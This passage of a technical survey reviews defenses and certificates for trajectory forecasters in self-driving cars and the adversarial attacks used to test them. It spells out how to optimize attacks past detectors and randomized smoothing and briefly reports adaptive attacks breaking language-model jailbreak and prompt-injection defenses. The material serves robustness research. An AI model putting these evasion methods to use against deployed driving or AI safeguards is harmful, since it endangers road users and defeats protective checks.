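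Suppose the safety distance s is 1 m, and 52% of the noisy forecasts end exactly 1 m from the true endpoint, spread evenly around a circle. The other 48% all end at one point 1.5 m from the true endpoint, so most forecasts are safe. If the smoothed forecaster returns the most central forecast, the one with the smallest average distance to all the others, it returns an unsafe one from the 48%, because the average distance is 0.87 m from their shared endpoint and at least 0.90 m from any point on the circle.

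*Center Smoothing* (Kumar and Goldstein, 2021) gives an argument that can close this gap. Its smoothed model returns the centre of the smallest ball that holds at least half of the noisy outputs. After an attack within the certified radius, the ball of radius s around the truth holds more than half of them, so the two balls must share at least one forecast. The smallest ball has radius at most s, because the ball around the truth also holds at least half of the outputs. The returned path and the truth are therefore each within s of the shared forecast, which puts them at most 2s apart.

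Finding the smallest ball exactly can be hard, so Kumar and Goldstein return the output with the smallest median distance to the rest, whose ball has at most twice the radius. This raises the limit to 3s, so a certificate for s = 1 m would support a 3 m guarantee for the path that the planner receives, provided that the forecaster used this rule and returned a single path.

Their own certificate does not need the true future path, so it can be used on the road. Suppose R/σ is 0.5. A region must then contain 69% of the noisy forecasts before an attack (slightly more with the sampling correction) to be sure of containing half of them afterward. If 69% lie within 0.6 m of the returned path, an attack can move that path by at most 1.2 m, or 1.8 m with the practical rule. Unlike the median box, this certificate limits the displacement of the whole path, so one could measure that displacement directly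 as ADE. As with the box, the returned path may be inaccurate even if an attack can barely move it.

The guarantee is also weak near the edge of the radius, where almost half of the noisy forecasts may be unsafe and nothing limits how far they miss. Cohen and colleagues note that an attack just inside a classifier's radius could bring the vote so close to a tie that the classifier would often have to abstain. They suggest certifying a smaller radius within which the majority keeps some margin. For forecasts, a designer could require that 90% of the noisy copies remain safe, which gives R = σ(Φ⁻¹(p) − Φ⁻¹(0.9)). With σ = 0.3 m and 1,000 copies, this lowers the largest radius that can be certified from 0.73 m to 0.34 m.

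### One pedestrian or everyone in the scene

*TrajRS* defines R as the amount each road user's history can change, but its theorem limits the combined change across all road users (the ℓ2 norm) to R, which allows much less change per person in a crowd. If ten pedestrians' histories change equally, a combined limit of 0.73 m allows each to change by only 0.73/√10 ≈ 0.23 m. Allowing 0.73 m for each would require a certified radius of 2.3 m, far above the maximum achievable with any practical number of samples.

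Radii from sparse and crowded scenes are not comparable unless the designer divides each radius by the square root of the number of people. This correction is unnecessary if only one person's history can change and the others are known exactly.

### Checking the forecaster as it is

All of these certificates apply to the smoothed forecaster. A company that has already tested a forecaster may prefer to check that one without smoothing it. *TrajPAC* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2023; a different group from the one behind the 2022 attack on vehicle forecasts) does this by sampling. It distinguishes label robustness, which means staying within s of the true future, from pure robustness, which means staying within s of the forecast made before the attack. Pure robustness can be checked without knowing the true future.

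Their method draws thousands of altered scenes at random, with every coordinate of every history shifted by up to r, and measures the ADE of each forecast. It then fits a linear function of the coordinates to those ADE values and finds the smallest margin λ that covers all the sampled deviations from it. A linear function reaches its maximum over a box at a corner, so the worst case takes no search:

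$$\text{bound}=\text{value at the original history}+r\sum_i|\alpha_i|+\lambda$$

where αᵢ is the coefficient of coordinate i. If the value is 0.6 m, r is 0.03 m, the coefficients sum to 5 and λ is 0.15 m, the bound is 0.90 m. That passes a limit of s = 1 m, and the answer is "yes". With λ = 0.3 m the bound would be 1.05 m. The method would then run the real forecaster at the worst corner and look through the samples. If it found a forecast beyond 1 m, the answer would be "no", and otherwise "unknown".

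Zhang and colleagues tested four forecasters from 2020 to 2022 on 15 cases from ETH/UCY, with r = 0.03 m. They set s at 1 m for label robustness and 0.5 m for pure robustness. They scored the best of 20 paths. MemoNet stores past paths and recalls similar ones, and MID generates paths by diffusion.

| Forecaster | Label: yes | Label: no | Label: unknown | Pure: yes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MemoNet | 13 | 2 | 0 | 15 |
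| Trajectron++ | 9 | 4 | 2 | 12 |
| MID | 6 | 8 | 1 | 14 |
| AgentFormer | 2 | 13 | 0 | 11 |

MemoNet and AgentFormer had almost the same clean best-of-20 ADE on these cases, 0.40 and 0.39 m, so ordinary accuracy does not explain the contrast between them. Some of the 13 failures out of 15 under shifts of only 3 cm may come from random sampling rather than from the altered histories. AgentFormer draws new random codes for every sample, and among tens of thousands of draws a few sets of 20 paths will be poor whatever the input. Running it equally often on the unaltered history would show how many failures to expect by chance.

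The ranking also depends on the radius. In one case, Zhang and colleagues raised r and recomputed the bounds:

| Shift per coordinate | MemoNet, bound | MemoNet, worst sample | Trajectron++, bound | Trajectron++, worst sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03 m | 0.98 m | 0.81 m | 1.01 m | 0.86 m |
| 0.05 m | 1.12 m | 0.87 m | 1.07 m | 0.86 m |
| 0.10 m | 1.49 m | 1.14 m | 1.12 m | 0.91 m |

At a radius of 3 cm, MemoNet passes and Trajectron++ narrowly does not, but at 10 cm MemoNet is clearly worse. A single case proves little about either forecaster, but it is a good reason to compare forecasters at more than one radius.

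The coefficients also show which past positions the forecast depends on most. These tend to be the most recent ones, and are usually the forecast pedestrian's own positions rather than the neighbours'.

### A guarantee with one per cent missing

"PAC" stands for "probably approximately correct". With 99% confidence, the true ADE differs from the linear function by more than λ on at most 1% of the altered scenes, when they are sampled uniformly from the box. This guarantee is limited to random errors, but an attacker does not choose scenes at random, and 1% of a box in many dimensions can still contain many scenes to exploit.

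A single pedestrian's history on ETH/UCY has 8 positions, or 16 coordinates. If an attack does harm only when all 16 shifts have the sign the attacker wants, a random draw meets that condition once in 2¹⁶ = 65,536 times, or 0.0015% of the time. The guarantee would still hold even if every one of those histories caused a huge error. Bahari and colleagues make a related objection, that the linear function depends on the distribution of perturbations used to fit it.

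Still, the linear bound improves on simply counting random samples because it extrapolates to the corners, where attacks usually end up. PGD attacks on Trajectron++ and AgentFormer found no violations in the "yes" or "unknown" cases. For label robustness, however, PGD succeeded in only about a third of the cases where sampling had already found a counterexample. PGD was therefore a rather weak check, perhaps because the random codes degraded its gradients, as they do in adversarial training. The deterministic attack from RobustTraj would be a fairer test.

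The number of samples grows with the crowd. For N neighbours and T past positions, the theorem asks for

$$n\ \ge\ \frac{2}{\epsilon}\Big(\ln\frac1\eta+2T(N+1)+1\Big)$$

where ε is the share of exceptions and η the chance that the guarantee fails, both 0.01. One pedestrian alone requires about 4,300 samples, and one with ten neighbours about 36,000. To save samples, Zhang and colleagues first fit the function roughly, then refit only the most influential coefficients on a fresh set. With 12,000 fresh samples, the theorem allows up to 54 of them.

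The runtime of seconds that Zhang and colleagues give for the method excludes sampling. At the speeds they report, the 42,000 samples for Trajectron++ take about 13 minutes per case, and the 32,000 for MemoNet take between 4.6 and 9.5 hours. MID was so slow that they cut its total to 7,000, which still takes more than 14 hours. Like *TrajRS*, the method is therefore suited to offline testing.

### Radii and attack budgets on one scale

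Studies express their limits in different norms and over histories of different lengths, so their numbers can't be compared directly. The table converts each limit to the total change in one road user's history (the L2 norm) and to the shift in each position if that change is spread evenly.

| Limit | As stated | Past positions | Total change | Shift per position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bahari and colleagues' certificate | 0.1 m in total | 9 | 0.10 m | 0.03 m |
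| TrajPAC | 0.03 m per coordinate | 8 | 0.12 m | 0.04 m |
| TrajRS, ceiling at σ = 0.3 m and 1,000 copies | 0.73 m in total | 8 | 0.73 m | 0.26 m |
| Attack on nuScenes, smaller budget | 0.5 m per coordinate | 4 | 1.41 m | 0.71 m |
| Attack on nuScenes, larger budget | 1 m per coordinate | 4 | 2.83 m | 1.41 m |

The last two rows are the budgets that Cao and colleagues used against RobustTraj. The smaller is about twice the ceiling for TrajRS and 14 times the radius of Bahari and colleagues. It is for attacks on cars, whereas the certificates in the table are for pedestrians. A shift of 0.7 m is a modest error in a car's position but more than a whole step for a pedestrian.

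Spreading the total evenly across positions is the mildest way for an attacker to use it. The attacker can instead concentrate it where it does the most damage, for example by moving the last two positions 0.52 m in opposite directions, which uses up 0.73 m. At intervals of 0.4 s, that changes a pedestrian's apparent speed by 2.6 m/s, enough to turn a walk into a run. A forecaster that repeats the last step would move its endpoint by almost 13 m. In a scene certified at 0.73 m, most noisy forecasts would withstand even this attack. That is possible only if the forecaster relies on much more than the latest step.

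To cover the smaller attack budget in full, a certificate has to reach 1.41 m. At σ = 0.3 m, this requires about 6 million copies per scene, all of them safe. With 1,000 copies, it requires σ = 0.58 m. Noise of that size changes a car's apparent speed by about 1.6 m/s when its history has two positions per second. A forecaster might handle that for a car moving at 10 m/s if it were trained on such noise. The same noise changes a pedestrian's apparent speed by about 2 m/s, which is faster than most people walk.

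## Averaging over noisy inputs without a certificate

Smoothing can use fewer noisy copies of the input and less noise if no certificate is needed. In March 2026, Schumann and colleagues averaged forecasts over 20 copies and judged the result only by its error under attack. They present smoothing as new to forecasting, although Bahari and colleagues had already used it to forecast pedestrian motion in 2024. Schumann and colleagues' contribution is a test on cars, against attacks that a driver could carry out.

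### The experiment

Schumann and colleagues smoothed the forecasters Trajectron++ and ADAPT on two datasets. L-GAP contains the simulated left turns across the path of an oncoming self-driving car. In rounD, recorded at German roundabouts, the attacker tries to enter in front of the self-driving car. The future-state attack could displace the attacker's car by up to 0.25, 0.5 or 1 m, and the noise had a standard deviation σ of 0.25, 0.5 or 1 m. On rounD, they also trained both forecasters on noisy histories.

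The smoothed forecast takes a plain mean for each of the K paths separately. Trajectron++ draws its paths at random, so averaging over 20 copies would shrink the random spread between paths by a factor of about √20 ≈ 4.5, even without input noise. That alone can lower an ADE averaged over all K paths. Averaging 20 forecasts of the same unaltered history would show how much of the improvement comes from this effect, but the study does not make that comparison.

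### Noise on positions and noise on controls

Position noise shifts each past position independently, so the path zigzags. Control noise changes the accelerations and curvatures that produce the path, and a vehicle model converts them back into positions. Control noise rarely produces impossible turns, so Schumann and colleagues expected it to do less harm to a forecaster that relies on physically plausible motion.

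To compare the two fairly, they chose the acceleration noise so that its accumulated effect on position roughly matches σ:

$$\sigma_a=\frac{\sqrt3\,\sigma}{\sqrt{H^3}\,\Delta t^2}$$

Here H is the number of past steps. An acceleration change a made k steps before the present shifts the present position by about kaΔt². The squares of these shifts sum to roughly H³σₐ²Δt⁴/3, which gives the formula. Control noise therefore grows from near zero at the oldest position to σ at the present one.

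Schumann, Hagenus and colleagues (2025) used 12 past positions at 10 Hz on L-GAP. The table shows the formula's results for that history and two others, with σ = 0.25 m.

| History | Acceleration implied by position noise | Acceleration noise on the controls |
|---|---|---|
| L-GAP, 12 positions at 10 Hz | 61 m/s² | 1.0 m/s² |
| Argoverse 2, 50 positions at 10 Hz | 61 m/s² | 0.12 m/s² |
| nuScenes, 4 positions at 2 Hz | 2.4 m/s² | 0.22 m/s² |

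At 10 Hz, position noise makes a car appear to accelerate at six times gravity. At 2 Hz, the same noise looks like ordinary driving, so there is less reason to use control noise at that rate. The attack may change each acceleration by at most 2 m/s². On L-GAP, the smallest control noise is about half that limit and the largest is twice it.

Adding noise to the positions also leaves any speeds and headings in the input unchanged. Unless the software recomputes these from the noisy positions, they will not match those positions.

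### Large gains in one case, almost none in another

The table shows ADE with σ = 0.25 m and no retraining.

| Forecaster and data | Noise | Clean | 0.25 m attack | 0.5 m attack | 1 m attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trajectron++, rounD | None | 0.12 m | 4.99 m | 5.56 m | 6.34 m |
| | Positions | 0.34 m | 1.41 m | 1.61 m | 2.71 m |
| | Controls | 0.53 m | 2.82 m | 3.03 m | 4.88 m |
| Trajectron++, L-GAP | None | 0.47 m | 0.66 m | 0.84 m | 2.06 m |
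| | Positions | 0.47 m | 0.64 m | 0.83 m | 2.02 m |
| | Controls | 0.64 m | 0.75 m | 0.76 m | 2.56 m |
| ADAPT, rounD | None | 0.54 m | 0.66 m | 0.65 m | 0.75 m |
| | Positions | 1.50 m | 1.58 m | 1.56 m | 1.64 m |
| | Controls | 0.49 m | 0.54 m | 0.55 m | 0.57 m |
| ADAPT, L-GAP | None | 1.17 m | 1.87 m | 2.26 m | 2.95 m |
| | Positions | 1.42 m | 1.62 m | 1.96 m | 2.72 m |
| | Controls | 1.16 m | 1.51 m | 1.56 m | 1.43 m |

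Position noise cuts Trajectron++'s error under a 0.5 m attack by 71% on rounD, but by only 1% on L-GAP. This may be because smoothing mainly evens out jumps in a forecaster's response, while averaging over symmetric noise doesn't change a response that is proportional to the displacement. On rounD, displacing the car by up to 0.25 m adds 4.9 m to the error, and raising the limit to 1 m adds only another 1.3 m. On L-GAP, the first two attack limits add 0.19 and 0.37 m, roughly in proportion to the displacement.

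ADAPT does better with control noise, which lowers its error under every attack on both datasets. Position noise nearly triples ADAPT's clean error on rounD and makes its error under attack higher than with no defense. Schumann and colleagues conclude that the best kind of noise depends on the forecaster.

More noise usually makes the forecasts worse. With control noise of σ = 1 m and no retraining, Trajectron++'s error under the 0.5 m attack on rounD rises to 10.8 m, almost twice the error without smoothing. A few extreme forecasts could be responsible, because if the forecast from one of 20 noisy copies is 100 m off, the mean shifts by 5 m. Schumann and colleagues leave α-smoothing, a form of trimmed smoothing, to later work.

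They also cite as an advantage of smoothing that the error depends less on the size of the attack. For ADAPT on L-GAP, raising the attack limit from 0.25 to 1 m increases the error by 1.09 m without smoothing but reduces it by 0.08 m with control noise. But a forecaster that ignores its input would also be unaffected by the size of the attack. With position noise of σ = 1 m, ADAPT's error on rounD stays between 3.54 and 3.57 m whatever the attack, and these are its worst results on that dataset.

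### Training on noisy histories

In training, Schumann and colleagues used one noisy copy of each history and drew new noise in every epoch (pass through the data), so each epoch took about as long as in ordinary training. This amounts to augmentation with random noise. The results on rounD, with the same noise in training and use, are:

| Noise | Trajectron++, clean | Trajectron++, 0.5 m attack | ADAPT, clean | ADAPT, 0.5 m attack |
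|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.12 m | 5.56 m | 0.54 m | 0.65 m |
| Positions, 0.25 m | 0.30 m | 1.25 m | 1.17 m | 1.17 m |
| Positions, 0.5 m | 0.48 m | 1.48 m | 1.42 m | 1.42 m |
| Positions, 1 m | 0.82 m | 1.51 m | 1.67 m | 1.67 m |
| Controls, 0.25 m | 0.38 m | 0.54 m | 0.65 m | 0.68 m |
| Controls, 0.5 m | 0.50 m | 0.56 m | 1.18 m | 1.18 m |
| Controls, 1 m | 0.92 m | 0.89 m | 1.92 m | 1.91 m |

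Smoothing with 0.25 m of control noise, combined with training on noise, reduced Trajectron++'s error under attack from 5.56 to 0.54 m, the largest improvement in the study. Smoothing alone reduced it only to 3.03 m, so about half of the reduction depends on training. The study doesn't test the noise-trained forecaster with a single run on the observed history, without added noise. If the forecaster did nearly as well in that test, the 20 noisy copies would be unnecessary.

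Training ADAPT on control noise raises its clean error to 0.65 m, from 0.49 m when the noise is added only at inference, and also raises its error under attack. Under the 1 m attack, ADAPT with control noise only at inference has an error of 0.57 m, compared with 0.93 m for the best-trained Trajectron++. The choice of forecaster can therefore matter as much as the details of smoothing.

### The claim about clean accuracy

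Smoothing improves robustness most for Trajectron++ on rounD, but it also more than triples the model's clean error, from 0.116 to 0.376 m, in the setting most robust to the 0.5 m attack. Even in the mildest case, the error rises to 0.300 m. The abstract's claim that smoothing improves robustness without compromising accuracy on ordinary data is therefore wrong for this model and dataset. The paper's results section notes the exception, but the abstract omits it and the conclusion describes the loss as marginal at most.

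The claim holds for the other three pairs of forecaster and dataset only with a well-chosen setting. Schumann and colleagues tested 36 combinations of forecaster, dataset, noise and training. Only three had a lower clean error than the same forecaster without smoothing, all with σ = 0.25 m and no retraining. Two of these improvements are 2 mm and 5 mm, which chance could easily produce with 20 random copies. The third, from 0.54 to 0.49 m for ADAPT on rounD, is larger and gives some support to the suggestion that smoothing counteracts overfitting.

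### Which forecaster the attack targeted

The paper doesn't specify whether PGD follows the gradients of the base forecaster or the smoothed one. It says only that the attack maximizes the ADE of "the prediction model".

The software suggests that the attack targets the base forecaster. The study's code is called General-Framework-Smoothing, so it appears to extend the group's existing test framework. Schumann and colleagues explain in *STEP* that this framework perturbs the data during dataset preparation, before each model is trained or tested on it. The attack's loss uses forecasts from a single altered history, with no averaging over noisy copies. A user could supply a smoothed forecaster as the attack's target model, but the paper doesn't mention doing so.

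Some of the results also suggest that the attack targeted the base forecaster. An attack that starts from the unaltered history and increases the smoothed forecaster's error should not leave that error below its clean value. In 9 of the 36 combinations, however, the error is below its clean value for at least one attack limit. Most of the differences are tiny, but for ADAPT on L-GAP with 1 m position noise, the error falls from 6.58 m on clean histories to 5.72 m under the strongest attack. Noisy gradients could also cause this, so the evidence is not conclusive, but an attack on the base forecaster is the most likely explanation.

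Testing a smoothed forecaster with an attack optimized against the base forecaster can understate its worst-case error. Suppose shifting a car's history sideways by δ moves a toy forecaster's output by 2δ, except between 0.19 and 0.21 m, where the forecast jumps a further 5 m. With a budget of 0.5 m, an attack on the base forecaster finds the jump and causes an error of about 5.4 m. When position noise of σ = 0.25 m is added to that shifted history, it stays in the interval only about 3% of the time, so the smoothed error is 0.56 m. An attacker who optimizes against the smoothed forecaster would ignore the jump and shift the history by the full 0.5 m, for an error of 1.08 m. Smoothing still helps a great deal, but the attack on the base forecaster makes the remaining error look about half as large as it is.

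If the attack targeted the base forecaster, the 0.54 m for Trajectron++ measures the harm from histories designed for a different network, because training on noise had also changed the weights. An attack that includes the averaging could do more harm, though attacking randomized defenses takes some care. Attacks on rounD tend to transfer between forecasters, so the change of weights alone probably doesn't explain the tenfold drop. Testing a second, ordinarily trained Trajectron++ on the same histories would show whether it does.

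### Choosing the noise on held-out data

A designer can turn these results into a procedure without relying on the abstract's claim or on either forecaster's best setting.

1. Set aside two groups of scenes, one for choosing the settings and one for the final test. Picking the best of a dozen settings on the same scenes that supply the reported error makes the defense look better than it is.
2. Decide how much clean error is acceptable before running any attack.
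3. Measure clean error with both kinds of noise at several levels, such as 0.05, 0.1, 0.25 and 0.5 m. Schumann and colleagues usually got their best results at 0.25 m, the lowest level they tried, so the best level may be lower still.
4. Try each remaining setting with noise in use only, in training only and in both. Include a version that averages 20 forecasts of the unaltered history.
5. Attack each of these versions separately, with the averaging inside the attack, and keep the one with the lowest attacked error.
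6. Increase the number of copies until repeated forecasts of the same history agree closely enough for the planner, then run the final test.

The number of copies needed depends on the kind of noise. If single noisy forecasts have a standard deviation s, the mean of N copies still varies by about s/√N. For a forecaster that repeats the last step 12 times, with an L-GAP history and σ = 0.25 m, position noise gives the endpoint a standard deviation of 4.4 m along each axis. The mean of 20 copies then still varies by 1.0 m, and reducing this to 0.1 m takes about 2,000 copies. With noise on the accelerations, s is about 0.7 m, and roughly 50 copies are enough. A trained network will probably use more of the history and vary less. Schumann and colleagues used 20 copies throughout, so it is unclear how much of ADAPT's poor accuracy with position noise would disappear with more copies.

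The total computation also grows with traffic. Schumann and colleagues' method adds noise only to the road user whose path it forecasts, but any road user might be an attacker, so the car has to smooth every forecast. With 20 road users and 20 copies each, that is 400 forecasts per update if the forecaster handles one road user at a time. Schumann and colleagues suggest that the planner could also use the spread of the extra forecasts to estimate how uncertain the forecaster is, but they have not tested this.

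The limit on clean error can determine which setting is chosen. With a limit of 10% above the unsmoothed error, the rule gives control noise of 0.25 m for ADAPT on both datasets and position noise of 0.25 m for Trajectron++ on L-GAP, but no setting qualifies for Trajectron++ on rounD. If the designer accepts a clean error of 0.35 m there, the best choice is training with position noise, which has an error of 1.25 m under the 0.5 m attack. Accepting 0.40 m allows training with control noise, which reduces the error under attack to 0.54 m. Both errors under attack would need to be remeasured with an attack on the smoothed forecaster before anyone relied on them.

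## Testing a defense against unfamiliar attacks

Attacking the smoothed forecaster directly would be a fairer test than attacking its base forecaster, but it would still cover only one attack. A real attacker may try to cause a different error, use a different search method, deviate further from the recorded path, alter another road user's history or tamper with the map. A designer can test these changes one at a time, but no published defense has been tested against all of them.

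### What to change

The designer first lists five properties of the perturbations used to build the defense: their goal, the search algorithm, the budget, the road users whose histories change, and the input channel. Each test then changes one property and keeps the other four, so that a jump in error can be traced to that change. The final tests combine the most harmful changes. The designer should also run every attack against the undefended forecaster to check whether the attack works.

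Suppose one attack causes errors of 2 and 6 m in two scenes, and another causes errors of 6 and 2 m. Each attack averages 4 m, but an attacker who can choose between them in each scene averages 6 m. Evaluations should therefore report the worst error in each scene, averaged over the scenes.

Tests of SSAT showed that robustness to one attack goal carries over only partly to others. Tests of a defense should therefore include attacks that aim to harm the planner. In the AdvDO study, Cao and colleagues also weighted each forecast error by how strongly the planner's costs depend on that forecast. AdvDO raised the weighted ADE of AgentFormer by 49%, compared with 85% for the ordinary ADE, so some of the added error was in forecasts that mattered little to the planner. An attack on the weighted error might do more harm with the same budget. Tests should also count collisions separately, because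 Schumann and colleagues caused collisions while barely reducing forecast accuracy.

Testers can change the attack algorithm by using more steps, random restarts or a search without gradients. For a search without gradients, Zhang and colleagues used particle swarm optimization, which moves ten candidate perturbations towards the best ones found so far, for up to 100 rounds. Replaying perturbations designed for another forecaster takes less work but can be a weak test. When they did this to Trajectron++, the errors were only about 16% as large as on the original forecaster. For FQA, which relies mainly on the last two positions, they were more than 60% as large.

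Tests should include perturbation budgets below and above the one used in training. A defense that holds at 0.5 m and collapses at 0.6 m is much less useful than one that degrades slowly, but a test at 0.5 m alone won't show the difference.

The choice of road users matters because altering one car's history can affect the forecasts for others. Under AdvDO, AgentFormer's ADE for the other road users was 2.03 m, about 11% above its usual error. The effect on the altered car's own forecast is much larger. When Zhang and colleagues removed half or all of the surrounding traffic, the error under attack hardly changed. A full test would alter the target alone, a neighbour alone and everyone together, and measure the error for each road user.

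An unfamiliar attack may alter the map instead of the trajectory histories. *A survey on robustness in trajectory prediction for autonomous vehicles* (2024) describes attacks that add small perturbations to the encoded map, and others that use a generative model to make realistic changes to the scene. Unaltered maps tend to help forecasters. Adding one to Trajectron++ lowered its ADE by 22% on clean histories and 31% under Zhang and colleagues' attack. But a forecaster that relies on the map to resist altered histories may be more vulnerable to an altered map.

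Attacks can also come through sensors. *A First Physical-World Trajectory Prediction Attack via LiDAR-induced Deceptions in Autonomous Driving* looks for position errors that an attacker can induce in the object detector and that also mislead the forecaster. On a public driving dataset, the attack led to collisions in up to 63% of cases.

### What each defense has faced

The table lists the attacks used in published tests of each defense, including retests by other groups. For the two certificates, it lists what each proof covers.

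| Defense | Goals | Algorithms | Budgets | Altered road users | Channel |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Augmentation and filtering | ADE, FDE and four directions | PGD, with and without physical limits | 0.5 and 1 m | One or all | Histories |
| Adversarial training on AdvDO | ADE | AdvDO, Zhang and colleagues' attack | 1 m | One | Histories |
| RobustTraj | ADE, over one or several frames | PGD, APGD, Zhang and colleagues' attack | 0.5 and 1 m, each on its own version | All, in the main test | Histories |
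| SSAT | ADE, FDE, summed coordinate errors, rightward, forward | PGD | 1 and 1.5 m | One | Histories |
| Smoothing without a certificate | ADE | PGD on controls | 0.25, 0.5 and 1 m | One | Histories |
| Bahari and colleagues' certificate | Any shift of the forecast | Any | 0.1 m in total | One or all | Histories |
| TrajRS | Leaving the safety distance | Any | Up to the certified radius | All | Histories |

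RobustTraj has been tested against the widest range of attack algorithms, but each version only at the perturbation budget it was trained on. Among the adversarially trained forecasters, SSAT has been tested against the most attack goals, but only with PGD. As the last column shows, none of the defenses in the table has been tested on altered maps, although the 2024 survey reports that training on such maps makes forecasters more robust to them.

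Newer attacks have mostly not been tested on defended forecasters. Schumann and colleagues seem to be the only researchers to report the error of defended forecasters under attack in 2025 or 2026, and it is unclear whether their attack targeted the smoothed version. *Real-Time Evaluation of Autonomous Systems under Adversarial Attacks* (2026) compares families of models trained on recordings of real intersections. All the models had similar, very low errors on clean data, so the differences under attack reflect each model's sensitivity. The paper reports FDE as well as ADE because the error from iterative attacks builds up towards the end of the path.

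### Attacks designed around the defense

Researchers working on image classifiers were slow to learn that a defense has to be tested against an adaptive attack, one designed with knowledge of the defense. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017), Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner examined ten detectors of altered images and got past all of them. The detectors had worked against attackers who were trying to fool only the classifier. Carlini and Wagner added the detector to the attack's objective, so they were searching for images that fooled both the classifier and the detector.

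The same change works on histories. If s is a detector's suspicion score and τ the threshold for an alarm, the attacker can solve

$$\max_{\delta\in\mathcal S}\ L\big(f(X+\delta),Y\big)-\lambda\max\big(0,\ s(X+\delta)-\tau\big)$$

The penalty is zero while the history stays below the detector's threshold, so the attacker can optimize freely until the history reaches it. Zhang and colleagues' rule is easy to evade this way because the variance of acceleration has a simple gradient. The rule caught 88% of their attacked histories, which suggests that the attack was not designed to avoid it.

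In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), Athalye, Carlini and Wagner studied nine defenses and found that seven relied on disrupting the gradients that attackers follow. They broke six of those completely and one partially. Some defenses processed the image with a step that has no useful gradient, such as rounding. To attack these, the researchers ran the step as usual when computing the output but replaced it with a smooth approximation when computing the gradient. Zhang and colleagues note that an attacker could treat a non-differentiable trajectory filter in the same way.

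For randomized defenses, the remedy is instead to average the gradient over many random draws. In the toy forecaster from the discussion of RobustTraj, the gradient from a single draw has a mean of 8 and a standard deviation of 16 before any perturbation, so it points the wrong way 31% of the time. Averaging 25 draws cuts the standard deviation to 3.2 and the error rate to 0.6%.

For a smoothed forecaster, the attacker should average the forecasts before computing the loss:

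$$\nabla_\delta\,L\Big(\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}f(X+\delta+\varepsilon_i),\ Y\Big)$$

Averaging the losses of the noisy copies can mislead the search for an attack. If one copy gives a forecast 5 m too far left and another gives one 5 m too far right, their average error is 5 m, but the smoothed forecast is exactly right. Judged by average error, the attack would wrongly appear successful. The final measurement should also use new noise, since an attack can overfit to the noise samples it was computed on.

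By 2020, most researchers who proposed a defense also tested it against adaptive attacks of their own. Florian Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues broke or seriously weakened all thirteen such defenses they examined in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*. The original tests had often used attacks that were too complicated or poorly matched to the defense. No single method had worked on all thirteen, so Tramèr and colleagues recommended finding each defense's weakest part and designing a simple attack against it.

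Testing image classifiers has since become more standardized. Many studies begin with AutoAttack, a 2020 set of four attacks, one of which uses no gradients. Forecasting seems to have no equivalent. A fixed set of attacks is only a minimum, though. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Milad Nasr, Carlini and colleagues tested twelve language-model defenses against jailbreaks and prompt injections, using gradient methods, reinforcement learning, random search and human attackers. Their attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defenses, although most of the original papers had reported success rates near zero. They argue that a defense should be tested against attackers who adapt their strategy to it and have plenty of computation.

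By that standard, the tests of forecasters are light. Zhang and colleagues ran PGD through their filter, and the 20-step attack on RobustTraj avoids random codes. But no one appears to have spent weeks trying to break someone else's defended forecaster.

### RobustTraj under a more constrained attack

Cao and colleagues tested RobustTraj and several rivals against Zhang and colleagues' attack. The results for AgentFormer with a 1 m budget are below, next to those for PGD without physical limits. All errors are best-of-5.

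| Defense | Clean ADE | ADE, Zhang and colleagues' attack | FDE, Zhang and colleagues' attack | ADE, PGD without physical limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.86 m | 3.34 m | 6.72 m | 8.57 m |
| Plain adversarial training | 2.56 m | 3.52 m | 6.75 m | 6.81 m |
| Augmentation and filtering | 2.13 m | 3.44 m | 6.17 m | 6.62 m |
| Filtering of flagged histories only | 2.03 m | 3.29 m | 6.22 m | 7.59 m |
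| RobustTraj | 1.95 m | 2.21 m | 4.31 m | 2.86 m |

Plain adversarial training and the combination of augmentation and filtering both gave a higher ADE than no defense, for the same reason as in the AdvDO experiments. Plain adversarial training cut the error that the attack added by 0.52 m, from 1.48 to 0.96 m, but raised the clean error by 0.70 m. Under unrestricted PGD, it cuts the added error by much more, so the same forecaster looks like a clear improvement.

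Across three forecasters and two budgets, plain adversarial training led to a higher ADE than no defense in five of the six cases, and augmentation with filtering did so in three. Whether a defense helps also depends on the measure. On AgentFormer with a 1 m budget, augmentation with filtering made ADE slightly worse but lowered FDE by 8%.

RobustTraj had the lowest ADE in all six cases. On AgentFormer at 1 m it cut the error by a third, and the attack added only 0.26 m. That is a good result, but the test was easier than it may appear. Zhang and colleagues' attack obeys physical limits that RobustTraj's training attack did not, and it raised the undefended forecaster's error by 78% less than PGD did. The paths it can produce should also fill only part of the 1 m ball that RobustTraj trained on, so only the search algorithm was new. A test with a 1.5 m budget, or with AdvDO, would better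 show how RobustTraj handles unfamiliar attacks.

### An attack that needs only a yes or no

DTP-Attack, which Li and colleagues published in March 2026, would be a useful addition because it does not rely on gradients, so poor gradients cannot make it fail. It uses only whether the forecast is wrong enough, for instance whether ADE exceeds 3.5 m. It searches for the smallest change that causes an error of that size, whereas PGD searches for the largest error within a fixed limit on the change.

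It works as follows.

1. Sample altered histories at random until one gives a "yes". This first history may be far from the original.
2. Take a small random step at right angles to the line back to the original history. If the answer turns to "no", try again with a shorter step.
3. Take a small step towards the original. If the answer turns to "no", shorten this step too.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the steps become tiny or the queries run out.

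Suppose the current history is 1 m from the original. A sideways step of 0.1 m increases the distance only to √1.01 ≈ 1.005 m, and a forward step of 0.1 m then reduces it to about 0.905 m. The sideways steps let the search move along the boundary between "yes" and "no" to where it is closer to the original.

In one scene with Trajectron++, the first altered history deviated by 9.48 m on Li and colleagues' measure. The deviation fell to 1.20 m after 24 queries and to 0.29 m after 2,007. Most of the improvement generally came within the first 300 queries.

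Li and colleagues tested GRIP++ and Trajectron++ on nuScenes and Apolloscape, plus the map-based Trajectron++ on nuScenes. On Apolloscape, the share of Trajectron++ forecasts that missed the true path rose from 3% to 55%, and the share that left the road rose from 1.5% to 24%. The average errors depend on the threshold that Li and colleagues chose. For Trajectron++ on Apolloscape, a threshold of 3.5 m resulted in an ADE of 4.23 m. A higher threshold would have produced a larger error and required a larger change.

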